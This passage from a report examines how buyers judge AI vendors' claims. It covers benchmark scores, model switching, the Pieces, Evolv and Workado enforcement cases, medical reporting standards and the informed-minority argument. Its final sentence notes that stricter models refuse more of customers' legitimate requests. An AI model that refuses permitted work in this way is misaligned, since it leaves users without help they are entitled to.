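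Buyers with less technical knowledge may trust benchmark scores. For *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), Samson, Gornishka and colleagues interviewed 18 people who work for the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even the technical staff were unfamiliar with well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, and they could not tell what a score meant for their own projects. They said seeing raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest and ignore models that might do the job equally well and suit the city's values better.

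Samson and colleagues published an overview of more than 30 models, which turns results from Dutch-language tests into simple ratings and adds cost, energy use and social bias. No model was best on every measure. The city's expert advisers had rated inclusion and factual accuracy as most important, while 429 users of the city's internal chatbot put quality and accuracy first by a wide margin and cared much less about inclusion. The paper does not report whether any department chose a different model after seeing the overview.

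Usage records show that developers do switch models. Much of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined OpenRouter data with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that the leading models changed often. More firms were using several models than before, although most still did the bulk of their work with one. *State of AI* (2026) reports that even modest changes in quality or speed can move programming work on OpenRouter from one company to another within a week.

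Usage records do not show why people switched. They may have read a launch table, run their own tests or copied other developers. Demirer and colleagues also found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet Anthropic's closed models handled more than 60% of programming requests on OpenRouter until November 2025. These customers were either paying for something the intelligence measure missed or not comparing prices.

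Benchmark scores still indicate what people like on average. Caoui (2025) analysed users' choices between pairs of anonymous answers and found that perceived quality was strongly associated with benchmark performance. Users' tastes differed mainly over style, such as length, tone and formatting.

### Disputed claims and who challenged them

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the company, after concluding from an investigation that such figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

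Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. It agreed to warn customers about possible harms and to be clearer about how it measures performance. Instead of clarifying its measurements, it may have an outside auditor substantiate its figures, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The terms run until 2029 (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*).

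A hospital could hardly have confirmed the advertised rate, because by the rule of three it would have needed about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error. But it could have found evidence against the rate with far fewer. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding a severe error in 1,000 summaries would be about 1%, so finding even one would have been a strong reason to question the figure. The hospital and Pieces might then have argued about what "severe" meant, since Pieces said the industry had no accepted way to classify these errors.

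The attorney general's office said its own investigation had led to the finding, and Fierce Healthcare's report mentions no complaints from hospitals. Two hospital groups, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, had also taken a prominent part in the company's $25 million funding round about a week earlier. Investors have less reason to dispute a company's figures in public.

A customer and a research firm found the problem with Evolv's AI weapons scanners before officials acted. In October 2022 a student took a knife through one at a high school in Utica, New York, and stabbed another student. After an internal inquiry, the superintendent said that the system "was not designed to detect knives", according to the BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. Replacing the scanners in its high schools cost the district another $250,000, according to The Intercept (2023). The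 Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons.

IPVM, a firm that researches security technology, reported that Evolv's scanners detected only 53% of knives. It also found that Evolv had paid for a report it called "fully independent" and that the company's executives had been allowed to edit it. LPM News' *FTC investigating company that makes JCPS new weapons detectors* (2023) reports that the station covered the doubts about Evolv in May 2023, while the school board in Jefferson County, Kentucky, was considering the scanners. In July the board voted 6 to 1 for a two-year contract worth $11.7 million.

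The FTC announced its settlement in November 2024, two years after the stabbing. Some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts, but Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible schools kept theirs. Schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, or had bought 15 or more, were not eligible. The 65 were therefore smaller buyers that had not run a long trial, and so were the most likely to have relied on the advertising.

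Schools may have stayed because they liked the product even though it fell short of the advertisements. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman quote several satisfied security directors. One had police officers carry "every weapon imaginable" through the scanners, and he knew that small knives could pass at the less sensitive settings. The publisher's sister investment fund held Evolv shares at the time, so the publisher had a reason to find happy customers.

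The same article reports that schools in Dorchester County, Maryland, ran 145,460 scans over seven months, which produced 33,515 alarms and 123 confirmed weapons. About 1 alarm in 270 was correct, compared with 1 in 22 for the hypothetical misuse detector described earlier. The false alarms frustrated staff, but on balance people there defended the system, perhaps because they thought it deterred students from bringing weapons, an effect the alarm figures do not measure.

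Public criticism changed what Evolv told buyers. After IPVM's reports, the company stopped promising to end "the active shooter and terrorist threat" and instead offered "safer experiences".

Other cases involved simpler products. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, according to the FTC's complaint. Guessing would be right half the time if half the texts were written by AI. The FTC's final order bars the company from advertising accuracy without reliable evidence. The FTC also pursued three companies over "Active Listening", a service that supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by phones and other devices. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to conversations and instead resold email lists (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*).

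| Vendor | Claim | Who found the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 | State officials | New disclosures, no penalty |
| Evolv | Detects all weapons | A school district, after a stabbing, and a research firm | 65 customers could cancel, and 5 did |
| Workado | 98% accurate | Independent testers, cited by the FTC | No accuracy claims without evidence |
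| "Active Listening" sellers | Targets advertisements using conversations | FTC officials, by the FTC's account | Proposed payments of $930,000 in total |

Rivals found none of these problems, although they do check one another's benchmark results, as when OpenAI checked Fable 5.2's. A rival gains little from exposing a small company and cannot test a scanner or hospital system it has no access to.

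The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the "Active Listening" case as a sign that the FTC will act for businesses as well as individual consumers. But the agency has narrowed its approach since 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the government told the agency to review past cases that might burden innovation, and in December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC concluded that possible misuse by customers did not make the tool itself illegal.

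The FTC still targets false claims about what a product can do. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a model's wrong answers would not by themselves break the law, but misleading customers about how often they occur could. The agency also warns in the proposal against burying important disclosures in fine print. If it applied that standard to launch posts, a vendor that mentioned a fallback model only in a footnote might have to make that disclosure more prominent.

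None of these cases involved a benchmark score for a general-purpose model. A claim like "the world's most intelligent model" is too vague to disprove the way one missed knife disproves "detects all weapons." Enforcement is also slow for products that vendors may replace within months. All these cases are American, and the pattern may differ in Europe, where regulators work under different laws.

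### What medicine learned by changing the reporter

Medicine has also tried to make researchers write better reports, so that less depends on the reader. The CONSORT checklist of 1996 was one of the main attempts. Ten years later, in a sample of 616 published trials, 47% of reports still did not define the primary outcome. Journals that endorse the checklist publish more complete reports, but they may differ from other journals in their editors, their budgets and the researchers they attract.

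*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) tested whether practical help would improve how researchers report trials. The study involved 46 journals that recommended CONSORT but didn't require a completed checklist. When editors asked researchers to revise a paper, they sent them a link to a website. The site randomly gave some researchers a checklist tailored to their type of trial, and the others only a tool for drawing a diagram of how patients moved through the trial.

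Ten assessors then checked 197 revised reports for the most important items that researchers often leave out. Reports in the checklist group included 51% of these items on average and the others 47%, a difference of 4 percentage points (confidence interval −2 to 10). Hopewell and colleagues had hoped for a difference of 15 points.

Part of the problem was that people misunderstood what the checklist was for. In almost a quarter of the 197 papers, the researchers chose the wrong version for their trial or missed one that applied. The team excluded 39% of all registered papers, mostly because they did not report a randomised trial. Hopewell and colleagues suggest educating researchers and editors better and earlier in the process. A reporting standard for AI tests, such as STREAM, could have the same problem if vendors filled it in just before a launch.

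Trial registration, in which researchers publicly name their primary outcome before they start, has a mixed record. It coincided with the more accurate reports of failed antidepressant trials described earlier. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019) examined 322 acupuncture trials and found that only 74 were registered on time. (The paper's summary gives 135, but that total includes trials registered late.) Of the 64 on-time trials that specified a primary outcome in print, 25 published a different outcome from the one registered. In 15 of those, the change favoured a statistically significant result.

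Registration also did not prevent spin. Among the 78 trials that failed on their primary outcome, 56% were reported in the abstract as showing that the treatment worked, and registered trials were no less likely to be reported this way. But without the register, nobody could have detected the 25 changed outcomes. A register of AI companies' planned tests would probably work the same way. Companies might still leave out bad results, but a rival or a journalist could compare the plan with the launch post and ask about the missing tests.

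### When a few expert buyers protect everyone

When the FTC began to investigate Evolv, the company replied that its customers were "seasoned security professionals, many of whom conduct their own test". The reply resembles what economists and legal scholars call the informed minority argument. If enough buyers can tell good products from bad ones, a vendor has to satisfy them, and buyers who never check get the better product too.

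Suppose a vendor sells software to 1,000 customers for $100 each. A carefully tested version costs $70 per customer to supply, and a careless one costs $60. Ordinary customers cannot tell the difference, but experts refuse to buy the careless version. The careful version earns $30 from every customer, or $30,000 in total. The careless version earns $40 from each ordinary customer and nothing from experts.

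| Experts among the 1,000 customers | Profit, careful version | Profit, careless version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $30,000 | $36,000 |
| 250 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 400 | $30,000 | $24,000 |

With fewer than 250 experts, the vendor earns more by being careless. The share of customers who must be experts is the extra cost of care per customer divided by the profit per customer on the careless version, here $10 ÷ $40, or 25%. If careful testing added only $1 per customer, 2.5% would be enough. This makes the argument stronger for AI, because a company that tests a model once can spread the cost over millions of customers.

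Experts can protect others only if the vendor sells everyone the same product. In many respects AI vendors do, since a small firm can usually buy the same model as a bank. But a bank can negotiate its own contract, choose a higher effort setting and write better instructions, so a small firm with a cheaper setup may not get the same good results.

Experts' scrutiny also helps other buyers only if they want the same things. Developers who test models on code may push vendors to improve at coding, but they will not notice whether a model summarises a patient's notes well or writes clear Dutch. Needs differ even among programmers. Itzhak and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a smaller open model from the same company on standard coding problems, using language models as judges. GPT-5.1 won 91% of the comparisons when the judges took an advanced programmer's point of view, but 3% when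 they took a beginner's. When the researchers rewrote the problems to suit each user, the figures were 58% and 77%. Real programmers might disagree with these judges, but a beginner would be unwise to assume that an expert's favourite is the best choice.

Experts also need to be able to switch vendors. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, and the frequent changes among the leading models suggest that many do. Schools that bought Evolv's scanners generally had multi-year contracts. A hospital that has connected a product to its patient records is probably more like the schools than the developers.

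Finally, the experts must be able to detect the fault and have a reason to care. Ordinary coding and office work meet these conditions fairly well, because buyers quickly notice bad answers and lose money on them. Expert buyers are much less likely to catch an error that occurs once in 100,000 summaries. They also have little to lose from weak safeguards against biological weapons, since the victims would mostly be other people. Some customers may even prefer weaker safeguards, because a stricter model refuses more of their legitimate requests.
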